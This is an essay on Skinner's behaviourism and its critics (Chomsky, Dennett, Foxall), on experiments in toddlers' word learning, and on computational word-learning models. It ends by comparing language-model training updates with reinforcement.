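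The reply is much weaker for the painting example. To test the hypothesis, someone would have to say beforehand which features of the painting and of the viewer's past will lead to which remark. This is possible in special cases. A teacher who has corrected a student's guesses about fifty paintings might well predict his guess about the next one, and anybody can make "Dutch" more likely by asking where the artist came from. But Skinner makes no such prediction for an unprompted remark, so saying that some property of the painting controlled it only expresses confidence that it had a cause.

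Beliefs don't do much better here. Even if we know that the viewer believes the painting is Dutch and tilted, we don't know which he will mention. A friend who knew that he liked to show off his knowledge of art would have some idea, but so would a behaviourist who knew how often people had praised him for it. Chomsky's example is therefore a good objection to Skinner's claim to have found a more objective way of explaining speech, but it isn't evidence that intentional vocabulary explains the remark. Chomsky himself wanted research into how the speaker's internal structure, much of which he suspected might be innate, processes information, and studying that is different from citing the speaker's beliefs.

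### Handing over a wallet for the first time

Chomsky joked that, on Skinner's account of threats, only someone who had been killed before would respond properly to "Your money or your life". This is a little unfair, since Skinner could appeal to a history of milder threats. Dennett used the same example to make a more careful objection in "Skinner Skinned", a 1978 essay reprinted in *Brainstorms* (Dennett, 1981).

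A man who has never been robbed hands his wallet to a robber with a gun, though nobody has ever reinforced him for doing so. Skinner has to say that this is an instance of some more general kind of behaviour that the man has learned, and Dennett asks what kind. The man hasn't been trained to empty his pockets for women with bombs either, yet presumably he would. If people have threatened him before, apologising for something he had said may usually have worked, but he doesn't try that with the robber.

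Dennett thinks experience has obviously taught the man that if he wants to avoid harm and believes someone is threatening him, he should do what he believes that person wants. This lesson covers both the gun and the bomb because it groups situations by what the man takes them to be. A gun, a bomb and a note pushed across a bank counter have little in common in how they look or sound, and when an actor points a gun and says the same words at a rehearsal, nobody hands over a wallet. We can sort these cases at once if we may ask what the victim thinks will happen to him. Otherwise we need a list of the sights and sounds that make up a threat, and somebody can always add to it.

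Skinner thought mental explanations were empty, much like the claim of a doctor in a Molière comedy that opium puts people to sleep because it has a *virtus dormitiva*, a power to put people to sleep. Dennett makes the same accusation against Skinner, whose explanation places an empty cause in the man's past instead of in his head. Skinner has no record of the episodes that taught the man to hand over his wallet. He infers that there must have been some, and that they resembled the robbery in whatever respect matters, because his theory requires it.

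Dennett's other example is a pair of chess computers that learn from experience, by adjusting how they evaluate positions based on earlier games. Someone leaves them to play each other overnight without recording the games, and by morning both have improved a great deal. With a full record of a computer's games, Skinner might after years of work predict its moves from those that had worked in similar positions, though Dennett adds that even a full record guarantees nothing unless you also know the computer's starting state. Without the record, Skinner's method gives him no basis for predicting the moves. A chess player can still predict many of them by assuming that the computer will make the best move it can find. Skinner could borrow her prediction and then say that the computer must have been reinforced overnight for making similar moves, but her prediction would be his only grounds for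 saying so.

The chess player's method has limits too. Dennett says she can predict the computer no better than she could predict a human stranger. If it had picked up a bad habit overnight, such as giving up too much to win a knight, she would expect good moves where it made poor ones. The lost record might have shown the habit forming, so knowing the history would have helped her a good deal, although knowing only that there was one hardly helps at all.

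Skinner's later work suggests a better answer about the robbery. He distinguished behaviour shaped directly by consequences from behaviour governed by rules. A rule can be any statement that specifies what will follow from what, such as "Your money or your life". The victim has heard many others since childhood, like "give that back or you'll go to your room", and has usually done well to act on them. We could test this suggestion about his past by studying people whose parents never carried out their threats.

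But the same man wouldn't give his wallet to a six-year-old who used the same words. We therefore need to know which statements people act on, and the natural answer is the ones they believe. The word "specifies" is also a problem, because the robber specifies a killing that won't happen if the man hands over his wallet. A statement about an event that never happens has the feature philosophers call intentionality. Skinner may have an account of how people come to respond to such statements, but he hasn't described the statements themselves without using an intentional word.

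### The part of Skinner's case that Dennett accepts

Dennett agrees with more of Skinner's attack on mental explanation than his title suggests, but not with most of Skinner's reasons. He points out that Skinner took several of them back. Skinner worried that minds would have to be non-physical, but played that worry down. He complained that mental events are hidden inside people and can only be inferred, yet he also accepted that people have a private world, that scientists infer things they can't see, and that physiologists would one day describe what happens under the skin.

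Dennett doesn't think that mental explanations are generally empty, either. Suppose we say that Tom takes the uptown bus because he wants to go to Macy's and believes that it is uptown. Unlike saying that Tom has an affinity for uptown buses, this explanation suggests that he would take a taxi if the buses stopped running, and that he would cross the road to catch a bus the other way if he learned that the store was downtown.

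The reason that Dennett accepts is that some explanations of behaviour assume a little man inside the head. Skinner described a television cartoon in which someone pricks a finger and the signal travels to a screen in the brain. A little man there wakes up, sees the screen and pulls a lever, and the finger draws back. The cartoon doesn't explain the little man's behaviour, which is as hard to explain as the whole person's. Dennett thinks that words such as "wants" and "believes" introduce the same problem less visibly. The explanation of Tom's bus ride works only if Tom is rational enough to put his belief and his desire together, so it can't explain how he comes to be rational. Dennett therefore thought that psychology has to explain the rationality that intentional theory assumes.

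According to Dennett, Skinner was wrong to conclude that psychologists should never assume intelligence they can't yet explain. Geneticists worked fruitfully for years with the idea of a gene as whatever transmits a heritable trait, before anyone knew what that was. Psychologists can likewise describe how a store of beliefs would have to function, as long as somebody eventually shows how a mechanism could function that way.

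Dennett also accuses Skinner of confusing explaining with explaining away. His example is the *Sphex* wasp, which drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. On learning this, we stop thinking she wants to make sure the burrow is safe. Skinner made a similar point to his students with a pigeon he was training to turn clockwise. When they said it expected or hoped for food, he told them they had observed nothing of the kind.

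Dennett thinks the simplicity of the explanation counts against the wasp's supposed intelligence. If Skinner had given his students hundreds of pages on the complicated mechanisms inside the pigeon, they might reasonably have gone on thinking it clever. Dennett says he would be persuaded that people are like the wasp if they handed over their wallets only after training, and kept doing so when the robber had shown them that the gun was empty or when he had a policeman on either side of him, but nobody expects people to behave this way.

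Skinner wavered between explaining beliefs and denying that they exist. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), he wrote that a person's belief that a floor will hold him depends on his past experience, and that we build "belief" by making an action more probable. On the next page, he wrote that when we change the strengths of someone's responses, we do not change "something called a preference". If the first passage is right, people have beliefs, and Skinner has explained what they are and where they come from. The second implies that there was no such thing to explain. Dennett thinks that Skinner needs the second view to show that science leaves no room for responsible agents, but that Skinner gives no argument for it.

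Skinner himself states his main objection more modestly. In a passage from *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he sets aside the puzzles about how mind and body interact and complains that "the world of the mind steals the show", so that people don't treat behaviour as a subject in its own right. This is a reasonable warning against neglecting behaviour, but a researcher could accept it and still think that the man gave up his wallet because he believed he would be shot.

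Place replied to Dennett in a chapter called "Skinner Re-skinned", and Dennett answered him in *Skinner Placed* (Dennett, 1987). Place concluded that they largely agreed about what was wrong with Skinner's reasons for rejecting mentalism. They still strongly disagreed about what mentalism is and whether science ever needs to give it up. Place thought that if he was right, Skinner's analysis of behaviour survived more or less intact and only the reasons for adopting it were threatened, whereas if Dennett was right, the analysis could not be kept either.

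Place is right that an analysis can be good even if its inventor adopted it for bad reasons. Skinner's distinction between asking and reporting is useful whatever he thought about little men. But the robbery example casts doubt on how much the analysis can explain, and better reasons for adopting it wouldn't remove that doubt. Place could accept the example, because he had already allowed that beliefs can explain what a competent adult does, and the man with the wallet is a competent adult. Explaining the man's behaviour this way, however, limits Skinner's analysis to a smaller part of human behaviour than Skinner intended.

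### Three gaps that successful prediction may leave

Chomsky and Dennett both doubt that Skinner's methods predict much of what people do. Foxall doesn't share this doubt, even about therapy and everyday economic life. In his 2007 article "Intentional Behaviorism", and in a reply to his critics a year later, he argued that successful prediction still leaves three gaps in the explanation. He wants behaviourists to continue their experiments as before, and to use intentional vocabulary openly where their own vocabulary can't explain behaviour.

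If a woman buys the same brand of coffee every week, a behaviourist who knows the prices, the special offers and her past purchases can predict her shopping quite well. Foxall thinks this leaves out the personal level, because it relates purchases to prices without referring to the person who makes them. She may think of the brand as the coffee her father drank, and if the shop changed the label, the same beans might no longer be that coffee to her. An extensional description can't capture this, for the same reason that it couldn't capture what Oedipus thought he was doing.

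The second gap Foxall identifies is in explaining the continuity of behaviour. The woman moves abroad, and a year later she finds the brand in a shop with unfamiliar shelves and buys it. A behaviourist will cite her history, but this leaves open what connects those past events to what she does now. We would naturally say that she still likes and recognises the coffee.

A gap remains when nobody knows the learning history. She may have started buying the coffee because of a free sample, because her parents bought it, or because a rival brand once made her ill. Any of these could have led to the same purchases. Foxall agrees that some learning history lies behind all such behaviour, but he calls it unscientific to simply assume that there must be one that explains the data. The problem is less severe for language models, because their developers can keep a record of the training, whereas nobody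 recorded most of what an adult has learned from.

Foxall thinks many behaviourists already fill these gaps with intentional vocabulary without admitting it. He mentions Malott, who used rules to explain how people can respond to long-delayed consequences. For example, someone may floss tonight because she tells herself that her teeth will decay if she doesn't, even though the decay would take years. Foxall accepts this kind of explanation but says it is intentional, because it depends on what she tells herself *about* her teeth.

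William Baum, a behaviourist, replied that intentional sentences are no more opaque than any others, and that speech isn't a matter of reference or content. Foxall answered that he was concerned with how scientists explain things, and that a behaviourist who slips into intentional language has changed to another kind of explanation, whatever made him do so. On continuity, Baum was content to let a past event explain present behaviour directly, despite the gap in time, until a better explanation was found. This is a respectable position, since Newton succeeded with a force that acted across empty space, though he couldn't say how it did so. But Newton knew where the sun was, whereas if we don't know what happened in the shopper's past, we can't say which events are supposed to explain her behaviour now.

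Max Hocutt, a philosopher, seemed to accept that the difference between the two approaches is one of language, and looked to physiology for what was missing. Physiologists may discover how her experiences altered her brain, and that would deal with continuity. Until then, they need a description of what they are looking for. "Whatever makes her go on preferring this coffee" is a fair start, much as "whatever transmits the trait" was for geneticists. Waiting for physiology is therefore no reason to avoid intentional vocabulary.

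Moore, who opposed mental explanation and in 2007 called mentalism "mischievous and deceptive", asked Foxall what he meant by intentionality and by extensional language. Foxall answered by citing the replacement test. Another critic, Marc Branch, objected that behaviourism isn't strictly extensional, because it includes theoretical terms such as "operant". Foxall replied, correctly, that theoretical terms need not be intentional. But the point Moore had earlier put to Place applies here too, since claims about operants can fail the replacement test. The boundary between intentional and extensional vocabulary is therefore less sharp than Foxall suggests. This doesn't help his critics much, because a blurred boundary doesn't explain why the woman buys the coffee.

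### When a belief explains no more than a lost history

Foxall goes too far in concluding from the missing history that intentional explanation is inescapable. Several histories could have led the woman to buy the same coffee, but so could several beliefs. She may think that it is the cheapest, that it tastes best or that her husband likes it. If we know only what she buys, picking one of these beliefs is as arbitrary as picking one of the histories. Saying that she buys the coffee because she prefers it, when we know of the preference only from what she buys, is circular in the same way as the explanation Molière's doctor gives.

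The belief does have a practical advantage, because we can check it now. If she thinks the coffee is the cheapest, she should change brands when she sees that another costs less. If she buys it for her husband, she may stop while he is away. We can also ask her. It is usually harder to find out whether someone gave her a free sample twenty years ago, though a diary or an old receipt might settle it, and then that history would also help explain why she buys the coffee.

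The robbery victim's belief passes this sort of check. The gun and the robber's words give us grounds for ascribing it before he reaches for his wallet, and it leads us to expect that he would act differently if he saw that the gun was empty. Suppose instead that a man gives his wallet to a stranger who has neither threatened him nor asked for anything. One onlooker says that the man must have believed he was in danger. Another says that something in his past must have reinforced giving wallets to strangers. Either could be right, but neither has explained why he did it until they find some evidence besides the act itself.

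## Whether two-year-olds need to read a speaker's intention to learn a word

When an adult says "gazzer" in front of four unfamiliar toys, a two-year-old has to connect the word with the right toy. Some psychologists think she does this by working out which toy the adult means. Others think it is enough that one of the toys catches her attention or comes to mind as she hears the word. Skinner's account of learning to report doesn't help much here, because the father in his example points to the puddle, whereas adults often name things without pointing and often talk about things that aren't there.

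This dispute is about whether the child ascribes intentions to the speaker, which is a separate question from whether a scientist has to ascribe beliefs and intentions to the child. If the child does think that the adult means the fourth toy, a scientist who reports this uses intentional vocabulary about the child. If the child doesn't think this, the scientist may still need that vocabulary for other things the child does. A child could learn "ball" simply because balls were around when people said it, and we might still explain why she crawls under the sofa by saying that she believes her ball is there.

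### A toy that only the adults hadn't seen

Akhtar, Carpenter and Tomasello (1996), in *The role of discourse novelty in early word learning*, had 24-month-olds play with two adults and three toys that had no names. The toys then went into a clear box with a fourth, which nobody had played with. The adults showed excitement about what was in the box and used a new word. Significantly more children learned the word as a name for the fourth toy than in a control condition. But that toy was new to the children as well as to the adults, so the children may just have picked whatever was new to them.

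In a second study, the child played with the fourth toy while the adults were away. When they came back and exclaimed over the box, she had already handled all four toys, and the fourth was new only to the adults. Children again learned the word as the fourth toy's name, which rules out the idea that they simply choose what they have never seen before. A natural conclusion is that they knew which toy the adults had not seen, knew that people get excited about new things, and combined the two.

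Samuelson and Smith (1998), in *Memory and attention make smart word learning*, thought this gave two-year-olds too much credit. The fourth toy also differed from the others because the child had played with it in changed surroundings, after the adults had gone. Something we meet in unusual surroundings can stand out in memory later, regardless of what anyone else knows about it.

The experiment included 48 children aged 18 to 28 months. The adults stayed throughout, but the child moved to a table with a special cloth to play with the fourth toy. Everyone had then seen every toy, yet the children still tended to give the new word to the fourth. So children can make the same choice as in the earlier study even when the adults know all the toys equally well. The children in the earlier study may still have used what the adults knew, since different causes can lead to the same choice.

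The special table is also a problem because an adult who takes one toy there has acted on purpose, and a child might reasonably conclude that the adult is interested in that toy and is now naming it. Diesendruck, Markson and colleagues (2004), in *Two-year-olds' sensitivity to speakers' intent*, tested this possibility with 72 two-year-olds by varying whether the change of surroundings looked intended. If standing out is all that matters, an accident that singles out a toy should work as well as a deliberate act. The results instead favoured the view that children are looking for what the speaker means, and that the change helps only when it seems relevant to that.

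This rules out the simplest attention account, on which anything that draws attention to a toy is enough for a child to learn its name. A more careful version could still explain the result. An accident may draw attention to the mishap instead of the toy, or children may have learned that when adults handle something deliberately, they often name it afterwards. The first explanation could be tested by measuring how long children look at the toy in each condition. But both explanations add an assumption to the attention account to fit a result that the intention-reading account predicted.

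The two accounts can also be combined. *Recency and rarity effects in disambiguating the focus of utterance*, which compares children with adults, suggests that children expect whatever stands out to them to stand out to other people. Such a child would need memory and attention to single out the fourth toy, and would then assume that the adult had it in mind. She would be ascribing a state of mind to the adult without tracking what the adult had seen.

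### Checking where the speaker is looking

The psychologist Dare Baldwin (1993) showed 19-month-olds two opaque containers, each holding a different unfamiliar toy. The experimenter looked into one container and named the toy without showing it. She then gave the child the toy from the other container to play with, and only afterwards the one she had named. Children who attached the word to the first toy they saw after hearing it would get it wrong. When the experimenter later asked for the toy by name, children chose correctly 67% of the time.

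*Pragmatically Framed Cross-Situational Noun Learning Using Computational Reinforcement Models* describes a later experiment in which Baldwin and colleagues compared speakers whom infants could and couldn't see. Infants aged 18 to 20 months formed a stable link between a new word and a toy when the speaker was in view and attending to the toy, but not when they heard the word at the right moment from somebody out of sight.

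Hearing a label consistently paired with an object may be enough for something weaker than learning a word. *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition* reports that 24-month-olds heard a hidden speaker consistently use a label when a certain object was present. They seem to have picked up the connection, and the paper suggests that children might store it without yet treating the label as the object's name, in case better evidence comes along. "She has learned the word" may therefore mean either that a child has picked up the connection or that she takes the label to be the object's name, much as "she knows what it is called" could mean two things for Olivia and her missing puzzle piece.

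Samuelson, Smith and colleagues proposed another explanation for results like Baldwin's, based on memory for places. On their account, the experimenter's gaze draws the child's attention to one container as the child hears the word, so the child links the word to that spot. The child also remembers which toy belongs there. Together, the two memories lead to the right toy without any representation of what the speaker meant. Their model of spatial attention, spatial memory and association reproduced their experimental results. It also predicted that location would help children connect words with objects in a way that other cues would not, and in a further experiment children did not use colour to make the connection. In more natural play, children learned words better if their parents happened to keep each toy in a consistent place while naming it.

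This is good evidence that memory for places helps children learn words, but it can't fully explain how slightly older children learn them. Nurmsoo and Bloom (2008), in *Preschoolers' Perspective Taking in Word Learning*, arranged two unfamiliar objects so that a child could see both but the experimenter could see only one. The experimenter looked straight at the object she could see and said either "There's the ..." or "Where's the ...", followed by a new word. Children aged two to four chose the object she was looking at more often after "There's" than after "Where's", although the older ones were more reliable. The experimenter looked at the same place in both cases, so children who only linked the word to that place would have chosen the same object after either phrase.

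Akhtar and Tomasello (1996), in *Two-year-olds learn words for absent objects and actions*, found that two-year-olds could learn words for things that were absent when they heard them. They inferred that early word learning doesn't depend at all on perceiving word and object together. That conclusion is much stronger than their evidence, which shows only that children don't always need to perceive the two together. A child could still learn most of her first hundred words from things in front of her.

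*Pragmatics and Social Cognition in Learning and Remembering Words* cites much evidence that cues to a speaker's intention shape word learning. They probably do, but such a cue can affect a child who doesn't use it as evidence of an intention. Similarly, blinking when something flies towards our eyes protects them whether or not we have thought about the danger.

### How a scientist could describe the child's choices

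We can describe each of these choices without intentional vocabulary. In one experiment, the child applies the new word to the toy that the adults haven't touched in front of her. In another, she applies it to the toy from the container the adult looked into. With either rule, we could predict the next child's choice in the same experiment about as well as by any other means.

The rules don't help us predict the result of the next experiment. Suppose the child knows that the adults watched through a window while she played with the fourth toy. They still haven't touched it in front of her, so by the first rule she will choose it. If she instead chooses the toy she thinks the adults are excited about, she should choose the fourth toy less often, because it is no longer new to them. As with Dennett's robbery victim, the intentional description covers cases that we would otherwise have to list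 one by one.

The weakness of the intentional account is that it is easy to adjust afterwards. If the children had preferred the toys the adults knew best, someone could have said that the children expected adults to name familiar things. Chomsky complained that Skinner could find a property of a painting to fit any remark about it, and an ascribed intention can likewise be chosen to fit any result. Diesendruck and colleagues avoid this objection because the two accounts led to different predictions before the children chose.

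Explaining the choices by attention and memory may still use intentional vocabulary. Attention is attention *to* something, and saying that the child remembers that the red toy was in the left-hand container ascribes a propositional attitude to her. The model based on places goes further towards avoiding this vocabulary because it replaces "she remembers that" with a process linking words, locations and objects. So a scientist needs to do more than deny that children read intentions to describe the children without intentional words.

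### A formula with the speaker's intention in it

Researchers can use computer models to compare word learning with and without information about the speaker's intention. The simplest alternative to reading intention is association across situations, in which the learner counts how often each word and object occur together. One version estimates the probability of a word given an object by dividing the number of times the two occurred together by the number of times the object was present. This method can wrongly pair objects with words like "look", which people say around all kinds of objects.

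Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Using Speakers' Referential Intentions to Model Early Cross-Situational Word Learning*, added a variable for what the speaker intends to refer to. The model searches for the lexicon, or list of word–object pairs, that best explains everything the child has heard. If L is a lexicon and C is the record of utterances and their surroundings, Bayes' rule gives:

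P(L | C) ∝ P(C | L) × P(L)

In words, a lexicon is more probable the better it predicts the record, and the more probable it was beforehand. The model favours short lexicons by making P(L) shrink exponentially with the number of pairs. For each situation, it then considers every set of objects, I, that the speaker might have meant, including the empty set, and treats them all as equally likely. The probability of hearing a word w is:

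γ × (average over the objects o in I of P_ref(w | o, L)) + (1 − γ) × P_non(w | L)

Here γ is the probability that the speaker uses a word to refer to something. P_ref is the probability of choosing w from the lexicon's names for an object, and P_non is the probability of saying w for some other reason. If I is empty, the first part is zero.

Suppose a child hears "bird" when only a toy bird is in view, and later hears "dax" when the bird and an unfamiliar toy are in view. She already has "bird" in her lexicon. For illustration, let γ be 0.8, let the language have ten words, all equally likely when they don't refer, and let each extra pair halve a lexicon's prior probability.

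If "dax" names the new toy and the speaker means only that toy, the probability of hearing "dax" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. It is 0.42 if she means both toys, and 0.02 if she means only the bird or neither. The average of the four is 0.32. The same arithmetic for the other possible lexicons gives:

| What "dax" names | Relative prior | Probability of "bird" earlier | Probability of "dax" now | Share of the total |
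|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither toy | 1 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 7% |
| The new toy | 1/2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 56% |
| The bird | 1/2 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 16% |
| Both toys | 1/4 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 22% |

The shares come from multiplying the three middle columns, and they add up to 101% because of rounding. The lexicon in which the new word names the new toy has the largest share, partly because a second name for the bird would have made the speaker less likely to call it "bird" earlier. Once the model has chosen this lexicon, it can also infer what the speaker meant. The probability that she meant only the new toy is 0.82 divided by the sum of the four probabilities (1.28), or 64%.

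A child who only counted would make the same choice here, because people said "dax" on the one occasion when the new toy was present but on only one of the two occasions when the bird was. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that several association models also handle this kind of case, so children's success at it isn't evidence that they represent intentions.

They compared the models on two videos, each about ten minutes long, of mothers and infants playing with toys. A human coder decided what counted as correct. Precision is the share of a model's answers that were correct, recall is the share of the correct answers that the model found, and the F score combines the two.

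| Model | Lexicon: precision | Lexicon: recall | Lexicon: F | Intended objects: F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting word–object pairings | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Best rival for the lexicon, adapted from machine translation | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Model with intentions | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The model with intentions learned a much more accurate lexicon, though it mistook "oink" for the name of a pig and "laugh" for the name of a cow. Its advantage in identifying the objects speakers meant was smaller. Frank and colleagues think it did well on the lexicon because it could leave out words that had no consistent referent and discount utterances that weren't about anything in view.

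For Baldwin's experiment, they specified that the speaker meant the first toy, and the model then strongly favoured the right pairing. With the numbers in the example above, the right pairing would make the word 41 times as likely as the wrong one. As they say, this isn't surprising, because they supplied the intention, which the infants are supposed to have inferred from the experimenter's gaze. An earlier paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Cross-Situational Word-Learning*, includes an extension that learns which social cues help identify what a speaker refers to.

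The model's "intention" is also much simpler than an ordinary one, because it is just a set of objects in the room. If the bird is the oldest toy in the house, the set containing the bird is the set containing the oldest toy. But a speaker can intend to refer to the bird without intending to refer to the oldest toy, just as Oedipus intentionally married Jocasta without intentionally marrying his mother. The model also can't represent a speaker who means something absent, except as someone who means nothing in view. Its scores would have been identical if its designers had called the variable "selected objects". The scores are good evidence that learners benefit from allowing for speech to be about some things and not others. They are weaker evidence that children think about speakers' minds, and Frank and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism in a child's brain.

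### Word learning from a child's head camera

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on what one child saw and heard, recorded by a head camera he wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers extracted 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of video, about 1% of his waking life in that period.

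The network turns each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for a frame and the utterance that accompanied it more alike, and makes mismatched lists less alike. If v is the list for a frame, u the list for its utterance and u′ the list for any utterance in the batch, training reduces:

−log [ exp(v·u / τ) ÷ Σ exp(v·u′ / τ) ]

The product v·u measures how well a frame and an utterance match, and τ controls how heavily the best matches count. The sum covers every utterance in the batch, including the right one. A second term compares each utterance with the frames in the same way. This is association across situations, using pictures instead of a researcher's list of objects, and nothing in it represents what the speaker meant.

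Vong and colleagues tested the network by giving it a word and four frames from the child's recordings, one of which showed what the word referred to. It chose the correct frame 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, where chance was 25%. When they shuffled the training data so that utterances were no longer paired with their own frames, accuracy fell to 26.7%. The network did worse with objects photographed on a white background, where it was correct 34.7% of the time across 64 categories.

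One of the network's mistakes was to associate "hand" with sand, because in the recordings people mostly talked about hands when the child was playing in sand. The record of what accompanied the word lets us predict that the network would match "hand" to pictures of sand, and it also explains why. We could make the same prediction by saying that the network believed "hand" was a word for sand, but we don't need to ascribe a belief in this case.

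ABAI's *News Flash*, a behaviour analysts' blog post, welcomed the result as support for the view that children learn language from experience, without the innate mechanism Chomsky proposed. The network shows that some words can be learned without such a mechanism. But it gives little support to Skinner's account, because nobody approved of the network's answers or fulfilled requests during its training.

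The study also doesn't show that a child could learn words without reading other people's intentions. Vong and colleagues point out that the child's own actions, attention and social engagement shaped the recordings. If he turned to look at what his mother was talking about, the camera turned too, so the network benefited from his following her interest without having to do so itself. They also trained the network on still frames and written words, and went through the same data many times.

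Later work has removed some of these limits. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input* (2025), Vong and Lake trained separate networks on recordings of three children, about 500 hours in all. The best accuracy for each child on 41 categories was 51%, 49% and 43%. They suspect that the last child's network did worse because the child's parents often talked to each other about things out of view. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), a team including Lake and Mengye Ren trained a network on one child's recordings in a single pass from beginning to end, and came much closer than earlier single-pass methods to the results of repeated training. *Objects Before Words* (2026) improved on the original network by 2.6 percentage points by first picking out candidate objects and following them briefly around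 each utterance.

The largest test so far, *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. The network scored 81.6% on photographs of 60 common objects, but only with a visual system already trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet. Accuracy was far lower with a visual system trained on the children's own videos. Association can therefore work well for a learner who can already recognise objects, but this amount of video did not teach the network to do that.

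They also used a commercial AI model to classify whether each utterance referred to something visible. It labelled about 10% of frames as having such an utterance, although a check against human judgements suggests the true figure is nearer 16%. Training on the labelled frames alone raised accuracy to 88.8%. Removing them from the full set greatly reduced accuracy, while removing an equal number of other frames improved it slightly.

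So a learner gains a great deal from knowing when people are talking about what is in front of her. The commercial model could identify those moments because it had already learned the words. A child has to find out some other way, perhaps by checking where the speaker is looking. Frank and colleagues cite earlier findings that toddlers who are more sensitive to social cues tend to learn words faster. That supports the idea that children use these cues, though Samuelson and Smith could say that the cues only direct attention.

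The networks also learn on a different schedule from children. They begin matching words to objects after relatively little data and improve gradually. One-year-olds know few of the tested words, even though they have had more hours of experience than the networks' whole training set contains. Children then learn the words very quickly over the following year. Frank and colleagues suggest that children may speed up because they get better at inferring what other people mean, because their memory and attention mature, or both.

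## What a language model's training history predicts

The recordings that Vong and colleagues' network learned from explain why it mistakenly linked the word "hand" with sand. A large language model's training history also includes the texts, feedback and objectives that produced its weights, and its developers can record nearly all of it. We can therefore use that history to predict the model's behaviour and then check the predictions, which nobody could do for the man who handed over his wallet.

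Developers rarely publish the record of a model's training, so other researchers have to use public collections of web text, such as C4, to estimate what the model was trained on. Even someone with the whole record would have to work out which parts influenced a given reply.

### How training changes the weights

Developers first train the network to predict text, by changing its weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

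L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, x_t is the token at position t in a text, and p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)) is the probability the network assigns to that token given the tokens before it. The sum (Σ) covers every position in the text. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the minus sign makes the loss positive. The loss would be zero only if the network assigned every token a probability of 1. If the network assigns "hill" a probability of 0.25 after "Jack and Jill went up the", that token adds 1.39 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5, it adds 0.69.

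After each batch of text, the software changes the weights:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The gradient, ∇L(θ), lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, and η is a small positive number that sets the step size. The network's last operation turns a score for each possible token into a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p and every other token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability. The network therefore changes a lot when it gave the actual next token a low probability, and hardly at all when it gave that token a probability near 1.

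Later, developers have the model write replies of its own, and people or software score them. The basic policy-gradient update is:

θ ← θ + η(R − b)∇log π_θ(y | x)

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the model's reply, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives exactly that reply to that prompt. R is the reply's score, and b is a baseline, often the average score. The gradient gives the direction in which to move the weights to make the reply more likely. The software moves the weights in that direction if the reply scored above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it scored below.

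Suppose a model can give only two answers to a question and gives the correct one 20% of the time. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.2. Subtracting this average from each score gives the correct answer a weight of 0.8 in the formula and the wrong one a weight of −0.2. The correct answer becomes more likely whichever answer the model writes, but the increase is much larger when it writes the correct one.

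The two updates are similar because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The second update would be the same as the first if people, rather than the model, had written the texts, and if every text had a weight of 1 instead of a weight based on how it was judged.

### How far this resembles reinforcement

The computer scientist Ronald Williams published the policy-gradient update in 1992 and called it REINFORCE. The name is fair because the update makes a response more likely in a given situation when a good consequence has followed it there, which is roughly what Skinner meant by a three-term contingency. The model has to produce a good reply at least occasionally before a score can strengthen it, so the update also needs an equivalent of babbling. A model that has already learned to predict human writing will produce plenty of candidate replies.

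Training has no equivalent of deprivation, which Chomsky listed among Skinner's basic notions. Salty food makes a child more likely to ask for water, but withholding scores from a model for a few hours doesn't make the next score more effective. A model that writes "Please give me some water" therefore isn't producing a mand, Skinner's term for a verbal response controlled by conditions such as deprivation. The score is more like approval, except that approval has to acquire its effect, while the score works from the first update because the update formula includes it.

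When training ends and a language model's replies are no longer scored, its trained behaviour doesn't fade the way a pigeon's would if the food stopped. This is because the model's weights no longer change, whatever users think of its replies.

The biggest difference is that most training doesn't involve consequences. When a network learns to predict a novel, the next word is the one the novelist wrote, whatever the network predicts. Skinner's child learns to say "water" because of what her parents do after she says it, whereas the network learns because software compares its prediction with a finished text and adjusts the network. This is closer to copying, and Skinner thought children had to learn even to copy through reinforcement.

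Neither formula mentions beliefs or wants. Both pass the replacement test because they concern tokens, not what the tokens stand for, so it doesn't matter that Gary and Ajar were the same man. We use intentional words again when we explain why a reply received its score, since a human tester may have preferred it for seeming true or kind. But this ascribes a judgement to the tester, not to the model.

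### Whether language models vindicate Skinner

*Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner's Approach to Language?* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that they do. According to the paper, the models' skill in conversation shows that a learner can acquire language from experience and that reinforcement plays a crucial part. Chomsky's review helped turn linguistics away from Skinner, so on this view the models reopen a question that many linguists had thought closed.

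In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi (2024) argues that language models learned grammar without the innate principles that Chomsky's followers had considered necessary. He asked ChatGPT for a story explaining how an ant could sink an aircraft carrier, and it wrote a coherent one in grammatical English. The opening words matched nothing on the internet, so the model hadn't copied them.

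But Piantadosi's argument counts against the second half of the preprint's claim. He stresses that the networks learn language by predicting text alone, and mentions human feedback only in a footnote, as a way for developers to suppress the horrible things that models pick up from the internet. If he is right, reinforcement makes a chatbot more polite and useful after it has learned the language. This is consistent with a general belief in learning from experience, which many of Skinner's opponents shared, but not with Skinner's own explanation of how that learning works.

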